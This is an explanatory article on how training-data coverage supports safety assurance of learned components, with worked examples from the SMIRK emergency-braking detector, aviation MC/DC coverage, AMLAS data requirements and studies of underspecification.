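# Training-data coverage in the assurance of machine learning: what it means and how to measure it

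## Learned components, input spaces and what coverage means in ordinary software

Training-data coverage is the extent to which a machine-learning system's training examples include the kinds of situations the system will meet in use. It matters for safety because machine learning is now used for tasks such as recognising pedestrians so that a car can brake, and the training examples largely determine how such software behaves. The word "coverage" comes from the testing of ordinary software, where it has exact definitions and is an established part of aircraft certification. For training data it has several competing definitions, and engineers have not agreed on one that supports a claim of safety.

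A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from fitting to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most systems that contain one also contain a lot of ordinary code.

### A pedestrian detector and how it learns

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car, along with its code, its data and the full argument for its safety. When the radar detects an object ahead, SMIRK calculates the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if the car and the object keep moving as they are. If that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest 752-by-480-pixel camera image to a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian and attaches a confidence score. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check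 whether the result is physically plausible. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes. Only the two networks are learned, and the rest of the system is ordinary Python code.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million of these parameters. Write $f_w(x)$ for the network's output on image $x$ with weights $w$. Each training example pairs an image $x_i$ with the right answer $y_i$, here the true position of the pedestrian, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the output is from that answer. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ examples small:

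$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The training program takes a few images at a time (eight, for SMIRK), works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. SMIRK's developers ran the program through their training images ten times, without anyone writing down what a leg or a coat looks like.

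A small $L(w)$ shows only that the network does well on the images it was trained on, so developers hold some data back. SMIRK's developers used about 80% of their development data as the training set, to set the weights. They used the remaining 27,843 images as the validation set, to choose a setting outside the weights, namely the confidence score above which a detection counts as a pedestrian. They chose 0.448, which kept false detections to the permitted rate of 0.1% per image. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the developers put all frames from a sequence in the same set.

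Validation images no longer give an independent score once they have influenced a setting, so developers also need test data, which influence neither weights nor settings. SMIRK has two test sets, following the method for building safety arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), published by the University of York. Developers check candidate models against "internal test data", while a separate team withholds "verification data" until the model is ready for release. The team does this because developers who see a particular failure can find a model that avoids it on that image but still fails on similar ones.

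Machine learning vocabulary can mislead software engineers. As Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, validation in software engineering means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, whereas in machine learning it means the developers' own repeated checks during training.

### Input space, factors and operational design domain

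The input space of a learned component is the set of all inputs it could receive. For SMIRK's detector, that is every possible image of 752 by 480 pixels. If each pixel holds three colour values from 0 to 255, there are $256^{1{,}082{,}880}$ possible images, a number with about 2.6 million digits. Nearly all would look like static, but the detector produces an output for each one.

Training offers little protection here. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) notes that almost all learning algorithms assume that the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and that nothing in a typical classifier checks whether they do. In Papernot's example, a model sorts insurance applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. Given the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, it must still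 pick one of the three. SMIRK's second network is meant to detect such inputs before the car brakes for them.

Engineers make the input space manageable by describing it with factors, which are named properties of an input such as the weather or the distance to the pedestrian. (Hawkins and colleagues call them "dimensions of variation".) SMIRK's developers generated their pedestrian images from a grid of factor values. A pedestrian crosses from the left or the right, at one of four speeds and seven angles, from one of ten distances, which makes 560 scenarios. In another 56, the pedestrian walks along the road, towards or away from the car. With eight pedestrian appearances, from a casually dressed woman to a construction worker, the total is 8 × 616 = 4,928 scenarios. This reduces a count with millions of digits to one with four, but it discards information. Two images can agree on every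 factor and differ in most of their pixels, and the description omits any property that nobody listed.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a car at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h. The images that the camera could record under these conditions make up the part of the input space that matters for safety.

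Specifying an ODD does not guarantee that a network will work throughout it. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) stress in *ML meets aerospace*, a study of how aviation's certification rules apply to machine learning, that measured performance holds for the distribution of the data used to measure it, which may be narrower than the ODD or otherwise different from it.

### The assurance case

An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A draft of the regulation also required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including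 its roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

SMIRK's safety case starts from two hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for something that is not one, which can also kill and which the driver has no chance to correct. Borg and colleagues derived requirements on the detector from these hazards. Some are numerical, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Another is much broader: the detector must perform as required in every situation that the car may encounter within the ODD. A finite set of test images cannot establish this on its own. The argument also needs a reason to think that the tested inputs represent the untested ones, and engineers of conventional software have long relied on coverage for part of that reason.

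### Coverage in aviation software

The best-developed use of coverage is in aviation. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it for DO-178B, then the main standard for airborne software. DO-178B's successor, DO-178C, still relies on the same measures. Coverage is a measure of testing rather than a way to test. The tutorial defines it as the extent to which a verification activity has satisfied its objectives, usually expressed as a percentage.

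Engineers first check requirements coverage by writing tests from the requirements and confirming that every requirement has tests for both normal and unusual inputs. They then run those tests and record which parts of the code ran, a measure called structural coverage. Structural coverage has several degrees of strictness, and the standard requires more of it as the consequences of a failure grow worse, from software level D up to level A.

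A three-line program shows the difference between them. It is a simplified version of SMIRK's braking decision, with `ttc` for the time to collision in seconds:

```
brake := false;
if pedestrian and (ttc < 4) then brake := true; end if;
send(brake);
```

The requirement is to brake if and only if there is a pedestrian and the time to collision is under four seconds. Suppose that the programmer typed "or" in place of "and". There are four possible combinations of the two conditions:

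| Pedestrian? | Under 4 s? | Required result | Result with the "or" mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brake | brake |
| no | no | no braking | no braking |
| yes | no | no braking | brake |
| no | yes | no braking | brake |

*Statement coverage* requires every statement to run at least once. A single test, with a pedestrian two seconds away, runs all three lines and scores 100%, but the faulty program passes it.

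*Decision coverage* requires the whole decision to come out both true and false. Adding a test with no pedestrian and nine seconds to spare achieves this and also gives each condition both of its values, but the faulty program still passes.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. In the first test, a pedestrian is two seconds away and the car must brake. A second test removes the pedestrian but keeps the time at two seconds, and a third keeps the pedestrian but raises the time to nine seconds. The car should not brake in either of these two tests, but the faulty program brakes in both, which reveals the mistake.

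For a decision with $n$ conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least $n+1$ tests, while testing every combination of $n$ independent inputs needs $2^n$. With two conditions, MC/DC needs only one fewer test, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of software from five airborne systems that found two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, compared with 37 tests for MC/DC. The standard requires statement coverage for levels A to C, decision coverage for levels A and B, and MC/DC only for level A.

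High structural coverage from these tests shows that each part of the code ran under a test that traces back to a requirement. A line that never ran points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement or a function nobody intended. This works only if the tests come from the requirements. If engineers wrote them by reading the code, they would be checking the code against itself.

Structural coverage does not show that the program gives the right output on inputs outside the tests. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly typed `ttc < 5`. The three MC/DC tests above use times of two and nine seconds, so the program would pass them all with full coverage but brake wrongly at four and a half seconds. Structural coverage also cannot reveal code that someone forgot to write, because it measures only code that exists. Even for a tested input, it shows only that the code ran. Checking that the output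 was right requires a separate comparison with the requirement.

Coverage is still useful in ordinary code because the same few instructions process every input that reaches a branch. A programmer wrote the branch to handle a particular class of cases, and a reviewer can read it and judge whether a test at two seconds is evidence of how the code behaves at three.

### Why the idea does not carry over

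A neural network has almost no branches of this kind. Its code loops over layers, and in each layer it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. It does nearly the same arithmetic whether the image shows a child, an empty road or static, but on different numbers. SMIRK's developers, for example, used a public detector design, YOLOv5, without modification. Everything specific to pedestrians on a country road is in a 14-megabyte file of fitted weights. With other weights, the same code would detect something else and have the same code coverage.

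In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, whose tasks ranged from reading handwritten digits to steering a car. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% for every network. The researchers also counted the neurons, the network's individual computing units, whose output rose above a set threshold on at least one of the ten inputs. That share never passed 34%, and in one image classifier it was 0.3%. The neuron count is a questionable measure, since Luettig and colleagues report studies in which neurons proved a poor substitute for lines of code, but the line coverage result does not depend on it. Because ten arbitrary inputs are enough to reach full line coverage, it cannot be used to distinguish a thorough set of tests from a careless one.

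Learned components are also harder to trace to requirements. An auditor can trace a requirement to a line of ordinary code such as `if pedestrian and (ttc < 4)`, but none of a model's 7.5 million weights corresponds to a requirement, and developers specify the behaviour only indirectly, through data, metrics and the choice of algorithm. Engineers can still achieve requirements coverage by writing a test for each requirement, but that coverage supports much weaker conclusions. Passing a test on an image of a pedestrian in a red coat does not guarantee correct behaviour for one in a blue coat, because the model has no readable branch that shows both are handled the same way.

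If code is the wrong thing to cover, engineers need to decide what to cover instead and with which data. SMIRK shows why the choice of data matters. Its 4,928 scenarios include all eight kinds of pedestrian in the ODD, but the developers deliberately trained the detector on only three: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data, so the detector was trained without any children even though the full dataset includes them.

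## The dataset as a design artefact

Whether a safety reviewer should object that SMIRK's training set contains no children depends on what kind of artefact a training set is. Some engineers treat it as a statement of requirements, some as source code, and others as part of the design, which has to satisfy requirements written elsewhere.

### Requirements, source code or design

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019), who both worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), propose treating the training data for a learned component as an abstract form of low-level requirement. They start from the aviation standard DO-178C. Engineers who follow it write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and break them down into low-level requirements, which tell a programmer how to do it, often in pseudo-code. Nobody writes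 low-level requirements for the behaviour of a learned component, and there would be little reason to use machine learning if someone could.

Under DO-178C, reviewers check low-level requirements for seven properties. Banks and Ashmore turn these into nine areas where developers need confidence in their data:

| The training data should | Matching property of low-level requirements |
|---|---|
| reflect the intent of the high-level requirements | traceable; algorithmically correct |
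| be free of bias | algorithmically correct |
| be sufficient | compliant with high-level requirements |
| be correct in form and meaning | accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
| address normal and abnormal conditions | compliant with high-level requirements |
| be consistent with themselves | accurate and consistent |
| conform to standards | conforming to standards |
| suit the computer that will run the model | compatible with that computer |
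| be verifiable | verifiable |

Their example is an imaginary drone that uses four sensor readings to work out whether it has landed. Sufficiency depends partly on variety: if the trial flights missed some kinds of weather, the operator may have to keep the drone out of that weather until more data arrive. For abnormal conditions, the data should include landings in which one sensor fails, such as an altimeter stuck at 100 feet, but not landings in which three fail at once. Self-consistency is hard to achieve because a very smooth landing on wet ground can produce readings much like those of flight, so nearly identical inputs get different labels. Fixing this may require an extra sensor rather than more data.

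Banks and Ashmore call the nine areas necessary and leave open whether they are sufficient. Their table shows that each traditional property has a counterpart in the data, which does not quite establish that all nine areas are necessary.

Machine-learning engineers are more likely to know the source-code view. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, put it forward in a 2017 essay called "Software 2.0", and Willison (2022) reproduces the central passage. In Karpathy's analogy, the source code is the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, together with the network architecture, which gives a rough outline of the program. Training compiles the two into a finished network. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a lecture summary, divides the work accordingly: the new kind of programmer labels data, and the old kind maintains the tools around the dataset. (Karpathy has since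 added a "Software 3.0", in which the program is a prompt in English, as Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, relates.)

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm treat the dataset as a design artefact in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They describe a lifecycle in which engineers write requirements for the dataset before designing and building it. The lifecycle follows ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that, under this specification, engineers derive dataset requirements from the safety requirements on the AI system.

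A mislabelled image shows how the views differ. Suppose a training image shows a man 40 metres ahead, but its label records an empty road. Treated as a requirement, the label means that the detector should ignore him. This contradicts the labels on neighbouring frames of the same video, so a reviewer looking for inconsistencies could find the error.

If the dataset is treated as source code, a wrong label is a bug, but training doesn't work like compiling. A compiler carries every instruction into the finished program, whereas training minimises an average loss, in SMIRK's case over roughly 111,000 images. One wrong label therefore has almost no influence, but the same error in every image of men in dark clothes could train the detector to miss them. Training also involves chance, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous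 Systems* that every model it produces is different. Reading the labels one by one, like code, is therefore the wrong kind of check. On the design view, a written requirement sets the permitted rate of label errors and forbids them from clustering in any one group, and a reviewer tests a sample of labels against it.

A missing condition, such as SMIRK's missing children, is a harder test. If the training set stated all the requirements, the detector would not have to find children, and missing one would not count as an error. Banks and Ashmore avoid this conclusion by keeping the high-level requirements, which a reviewer can compare with the data. On the source-code view, the missing children are code that nobody wrote. When ordinary code lacks a branch, a programmer can read what the program will do instead, but nobody can tell from the training data what a network trained without children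 will output for a child. In a reply to Karpathy's essay, Boykis (2017) quotes its warning that such systems can "silently fail" by adopting biases from their training data.

On the design view, the reviewer compares the dataset with the written requirement and looks for a recorded reason for any gap. SMIRK's omission of children could pass this review if the developers had left them out to test whether the detector generalises from adults, and if it then performed well on children. The design view is the most useful of the three for assurance because it gives the reviewer something to check the data against. It is also compatible with using the nine areas as a checklist and with applying the change control used for source code to the dataset.

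### Writing data requirements

AMLAS, the York method that SMIRK's developers followed, puts the design view into practice. Its data stage consists of four activities, and the first is to define data requirements. Engineers start from the safety requirements on the learned component and write down what the data must be like for a model to meet them. Hawkins and colleagues group these requirements under four properties that Ashmore and colleagues had identified as desirable in any dataset used for assurance. (The EU's AI Act uses similar terms for the data behind high-risk systems.)

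*Relevant* data match the intended use. German road signs are not relevant to a car meant for British roads, and aerial photographs are not relevant to a camera behind a windscreen. Data can also become irrelevant through leakage, when they contain information that the system will not have in use. For instance, hospital patient ID numbers may follow a pattern among patients already diagnosed, and a model can learn that pattern instead of the disease.

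*Complete* data have suitable distributions and combinations of features across the possible inputs. A set of animal photographs in which each species always appears against the same background is incomplete, even if no species is missing. Ashmore and colleagues ask developers to consider inputs expected in normal operation (such as images taken with a fly on the camera lens), inputs that arise when another part of the system fails (such as images taken through a cracked lens), and inputs that an attacker might craft. They list measuring completeness over the operational domain as an open problem. Engineers also use "complete" in a narrower sense that is easier to check, to mean that every required region or combination has data.

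*Balanced* data have suitable numbers of examples of each class and feature. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for both sexes. Balance often conflicts with representativeness, which means that data occur in the proportions expected in use. On SMIRK's country road, most camera images would contain no pedestrians, so a representative training set would contain few of them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, accept that developers may include rare events more often than they occur in use. A data requirement therefore has to specify which proportions the data should have.

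*Accurate* data have correct measurements and labels. Labellers need a rule for ambiguous cases, such as whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Accuracy also depends on how labellers settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye scans. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists resolved their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

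For SMIRK's detector, a completeness requirement could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | For each of the eight pedestrian appearances in the ODD, the training set shall contain at least one video sequence of that pedestrian crossing from the left and one from the right, at each of the ten distances on the scenario grid. |
| Hazard | The car does not brake because the detector misses a pedestrian. |
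| Detector requirement | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. |
| Reason | Body size, clothing and distance change how a pedestrian looks to the camera. |
| Check | Count the sequences for all 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 combinations. |
| Exceptions | List every empty combination with the reason for accepting it. |

The wording is illustrative, but the numbers come from SMIRK. Because its actual training set has three appearances, it can fill at most 60 of the 160 combinations. The developers would have to add data for the other 100 or explain why they are missing, and one explanation might cover them all.

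AMLAS also requires a report that justifies the data requirements themselves. The report has to use expert review and statistical analysis to explain why data that meets those requirements would be enough to build a model that meets the safety requirements. In the example, someone would have to justify requiring "at least one" sequence rather than fifty.

### Building and checking the data

The second activity is to generate the data, as separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Developers collect samples and preprocess them, for example by adding labels. Where real samples are too dangerous or expensive to obtain, they augment the data with artificial ones. If a model has to tolerate chest X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees, developers can add copies of each image rotated in steps of one degree.

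Many different datasets could meet the same requirements, so developers keep a data generation log of their choices and the reasons for them. Writing a reason for each of 111,000 images would be impractical, but developers can give one for each source, batch and processing step. If the footage comes from an experimental car that handles differently from the final model, they should explain in the log why the footage is still valid. If the data come from a simulator, they should record its settings so that they can reproduce the data.

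The third activity is validation, which here means checking the data against the data requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Developers must fill such gaps or justify them. They might justify a gap, for instance, because no team can reasonably film a small child running in front of a fast car.

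Paterson and colleagues work through the stage for a stop-sign detector on British roads. Their images came from Germany, so they call for finding and removing images of signs that Britain does not use. Few images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. They had also required equal numbers of images of each sign in the highway code, but warnings about particular kinds of wildlife were too rare, so they merged these into a single class. This made the numbers equal, but the detector can no longer tell a deer warning from a toad warning. Such a change belongs in the detector's requirements, where a safety engineer would see it, as well as in a record of data preparation.

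People other than the developers should carry out some of these checks. AMLAS already assigns the verification data to a separate team, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviews of a dataset's size, distribution, quality and security. Labels take the most work to review. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, most of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. One engineer told them that no script could detect a lane marking labelled in the wrong place in laser-scanner data, and that people could not check every marking. The engineer's team trained a model on the labels and re-examined the sequences where the model's loss was unusually high. This method finds many errors with little effort, but it tends to miss mistakes that the labellers make consistently, because the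 model learned from labels of the same kind. Reviewers therefore still need to check an independent sample by hand.

In the fourth activity, engineers assemble the results into an argument that the data are sufficient. The argument rests on two claims: that the data requirements are good enough to make an acceptable model possible, and that the data meet those requirements. Hawkins and colleagues say "possible" because data alone cannot guarantee a safe model. A poor choice of model or training method can still produce an unsafe model from a good dataset.

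### Traceability and change

Engineers need to be able to trace from each hazard to the data that address it, and back again. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest dividing the data into groups and tagging each with the cause of a hazard, such as a partly hidden pedestrian. The tags are for reviewers only, not for training. An engineer can use them to show that a hazard's causes appear in the training and test data. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may still not show that the data cover those causes completely, because nobody can trace a group of images to particular lines of code in the trained model.

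Tracing a failure back to its source in the data is also difficult. Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees could do it, but only through slow experiments. The difficulty was partly organisational. Separate teams owned the data sources, the models and the checks, and nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. A safety plan can at least address that part of the problem by making one person responsible for the chain.

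Version control means keeping every version of a file and recording who changed it and why. For a learned component, it has to include the images, the labels and the code that prepared them, so that developers can identify exactly which data produced a given model. Ashmore and colleagues call for protection against both accidental and unauthorised changes, since an attacker who alters a few examples can plant a hidden behaviour in the model. They also note that ordinary version-control methods may work poorly for large collections of files that are not text. A reviewer can read old and new lines of code side by side, but a comparison of two image archives shows only which files changed, not that the new version has fewer distant pedestrians. A more useful record would give the number of images for each factor value before and after the change.

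Even a small change to the data can affect the whole model. If SMIRK's developers added images of children to the training set, they would have to retrain the detector, which could alter any of its weights. The existing test results for adults would come from the old model, so the developers would have to rerun every test and choose a new confidence threshold. If they had added the children because the detector failed on them in verification, they would also need new verification images, since the old ones would have influenced the design.

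Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this kind of retesting after changes to make up for the lack of detailed traceability. They add that new data can also undermine evidence from simulations and road trials, and that a new version must perform at least as well as the old one. Comparing average scores is not enough, because better results on children could hide worse results on construction workers.

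### Why data are hard to specify

Changing a dataset is difficult partly because one image serves many requirements. A picture of a man in business clothes crossing from the left at 40 metres counts towards the requirements on clothing, direction and distance. If developers remove some of these pictures to balance the types of clothing, they may leave too few at 40 metres. Programmers have a similar problem when they change a function that many parts of a program share, but they can look up which parts use it.

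Requirements also do not break down into individual images. An engineer can divide "brake if there is a pedestrian and the time to collision is under four seconds" into two conditions and write code for each, but "identify a person in any pose" has no such parts. A developer can collect images of a thousand poses, but no image corresponds to a specific part of the requirement, and together they do not cover every possible pose. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that, for learned components, developers cannot fully preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down, which is one of the basic principles of software safety.

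For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people from industry and academia, including function developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The study involved five companies, in fields from cars to telecommunications. The researchers extracted 117 statements about training data, grouped them into themes and discussed the themes with a focus group of thirteen researchers. They identified 17 challenges across training data and runtime monitors, which check a model while it is in use.

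Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data and criteria for its completeness. "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" one of them asked. Another was required to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Four said they lacked guidelines for choosing data, which engineers often did by undocumented habit. Three blamed an unclear design domain. Heyn and colleagues also found that the design domain sometimes depended on the available data, the reverse of the order in AMLAS.

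The study is small, and contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview, so its counts do not show how common each problem is. Three members of the focus group had also been interviewed. Five people complained that the safety standards at their companies gave no suitable guidance on machine learning, but this was before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. Even so, a standard does not specify the numbers for a particular system. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) proposes reaching them by breaking a broad goal for the data into narrower ones before anyone selects a dataset.

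These difficulties concern how to choose good data requirements. Checking a written requirement is much easier, even when nobody can fully specify the model's behaviour. For example, anyone can count the sequences that show a child, even though no engineer can define a child in terms of pixels. Hawkins and colleagues recognise the appeal of leaving requirements implicit in the data, but object that this fails for rare events such as accidents, where developers still have to show that the system controls the risk. Nothing in a dataset without children alerts a reviewer to their absence, but a written list of eight pedestrian appearances makes the gap obvious.

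If a requirement sets the share of night images at 20% and every image has a record of its lighting, a reviewer can confirm in minutes that the dataset meets it. But justifying 20% rather than 10% requires evidence of how the model's errors at night depend on the amount of night data.

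## The argument from data coverage to safe behaviour

Requiring 20% of the training images to be taken at night makes a car safer only if a detector trained on those images behaves acceptably at night. Engineers rely on this assumption whenever they offer coverage as evidence of safety, but they rarely state it.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states the conclusion that such an argument has to reach. Let $I$ be the input space, $A(i)$ the assumption that input $i$ falls within the intended operating conditions, and $G$ the guarantee that the output of the system $M$ must satisfy:

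$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

SMIRK's requirement for correct detection throughout the ODD has this form, and engineers have to infer that it holds from a sample. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. In an example analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton gives a balanced training set as a remedy for missed pedestrians, and coverage of the ODD as the way to measure that remedy. The reasoning behind this has four premises:

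1. The chosen factors capture everything that affects correct behaviour.
2. Inputs in one region are alike for the learned component.
3. The data hold enough correct examples of every region.
4. A component trained on enough examples of a region behaves acceptably there.

Therefore, the component behaves acceptably throughout the domain. A region here is a set of inputs with the same factor values, such as all images of a child crossing from the left at 40 metres.

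The argument is attractive because it does not depend on how often each region occurs. If $w_r$ is the share of inputs that come from region $r$ in use, and $p_r$ is the failure rate there, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_r w_r\, p_r \le \max_r p_r$$

If a detector fails on at most one input in a thousand in every region, it also fails on at most one in a thousand overall, however often inputs come from each region. Average accuracy does depend on how often they come from each region, and Burton points out that engineers can never fully know these frequencies for something as complex as driving.

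The conclusion applies only inside the domain. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a stop-sign recogniser for German roads that is allowed to miss a sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time. They assume that it fails on every input from outside the domain, because nobody can test a fair sample of those inputs. If 0.05% of inputs come from outside, perhaps because the car has crossed into France, the permitted failure rate inside the domain drops to about 0.15%.

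### Whether the factors capture everything

This premise is most plausible when a component has few inputs. Banks and Ashmore's imaginary drone uses four sensor readings, so its developers can use the readings as factors and leave out nothing that the component receives. When the input is camera images, developers can at least narrow the ODD so that there are fewer properties to overlook, as SMIRK's developers did by limiting it to a clear day, an open road and a single pedestrian.

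Even a long list of factors can omit an important one. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, examined a network that marks railway track in images taken from trains. They found that 712 of the 714 possible pairs of descriptive labels (99.71%) occurred together in the dataset. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Real fog might have a different effect, but the coverage figure did not reveal this weakness.

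Medical researchers call a related problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain important unlabelled subgroups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. It also shows that simple clustering of the images can help to find these subgroups. This is the best defence of the premise, because developers can search for groups with high error rates and add whatever distinguishes them to the list of factors. But the search works only for properties that vary in the data already collected, so it cannot reveal that fog matters if no image shows fog.

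### Whether inputs in a region are alike

The argument assumes that a network treats images from the same region alike. This must be partly true, since most networks do well on held-out data, and a network that treated every new image as unrelated to its training images would not. But engineers define the regions using factors that describe the task as they see it, while the network may respond to other properties of the image. The regions may therefore not match the groups of images that the network treats alike.

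Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, found a mismatch of this kind. They trained networks to detect three conditions in chest X-rays, then grouped the test images by their balance of broad shading and fine detail, which clinical records do not include. Performance differed more between these groups, sometimes nearly twice as much, than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of positive and negative cases. Visible and demographic differences did not readily explain the pattern. A network can therefore perform differently on X-rays that match on every recorded factor.

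How much a network treats as alike also depends on random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then used a program that tries to prove that no change to an image within a tiny limit would alter the network's answer. At one such limit, the program succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. A failed proof does not always mean that some change within the limit would alter the answer, because the program stopped after five minutes. Even so, engineers cannot establish this premise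 from the data alone and have to test the trained network.

### Whether every region has enough correct examples

This is the easiest premise to check, because developers can count the examples in each region and inspect a sample of the labels. The harder part is deciding what counts as "enough". Sahu and Carlan note that a single image is sufficient to cover a critical combination under the measure they used. Fifty neighbouring frames from one video add little more information, and none of them helps if the labels are wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend listing such reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, and answering each one in the safety case. One of their defeaters is that the conditions in use may change over time, so a dataset that was sufficient at release may later become insufficient.

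For the third and fourth premises both to be meaningful, developers need to decide in advance how many examples are "enough" and then find out whether that number produces acceptable behaviour. If they instead define "enough" as however many examples the component needs to behave acceptably, the fourth premise is true by definition, but nobody can confirm the third by counting.

### Underspecification

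There is good evidence that enough training examples produce reliable performance on inputs similar to them. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but most of this was luck with the particular test images. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. The networks still disagreed about individual images; for example, only 36.2% of networks classified one image correctly. Accuracy also varied much more between runs when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images.

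D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied that situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They illustrate this partly with an epidemic in which infections at first grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only the difference between the two terms. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so the two models fit the early weeks equally well. But the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 40%.

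To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with different seeds. They also took a larger network, BiT, that had already been trained on a much bigger image collection, and finished its training in 30 slightly different ways. They then gave both sets of networks stress tests, which are tests designed to probe a particular weakness. The table shows the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets:

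| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 networks scored nearly the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones. The larger network was more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores also diverged in the stress tests.

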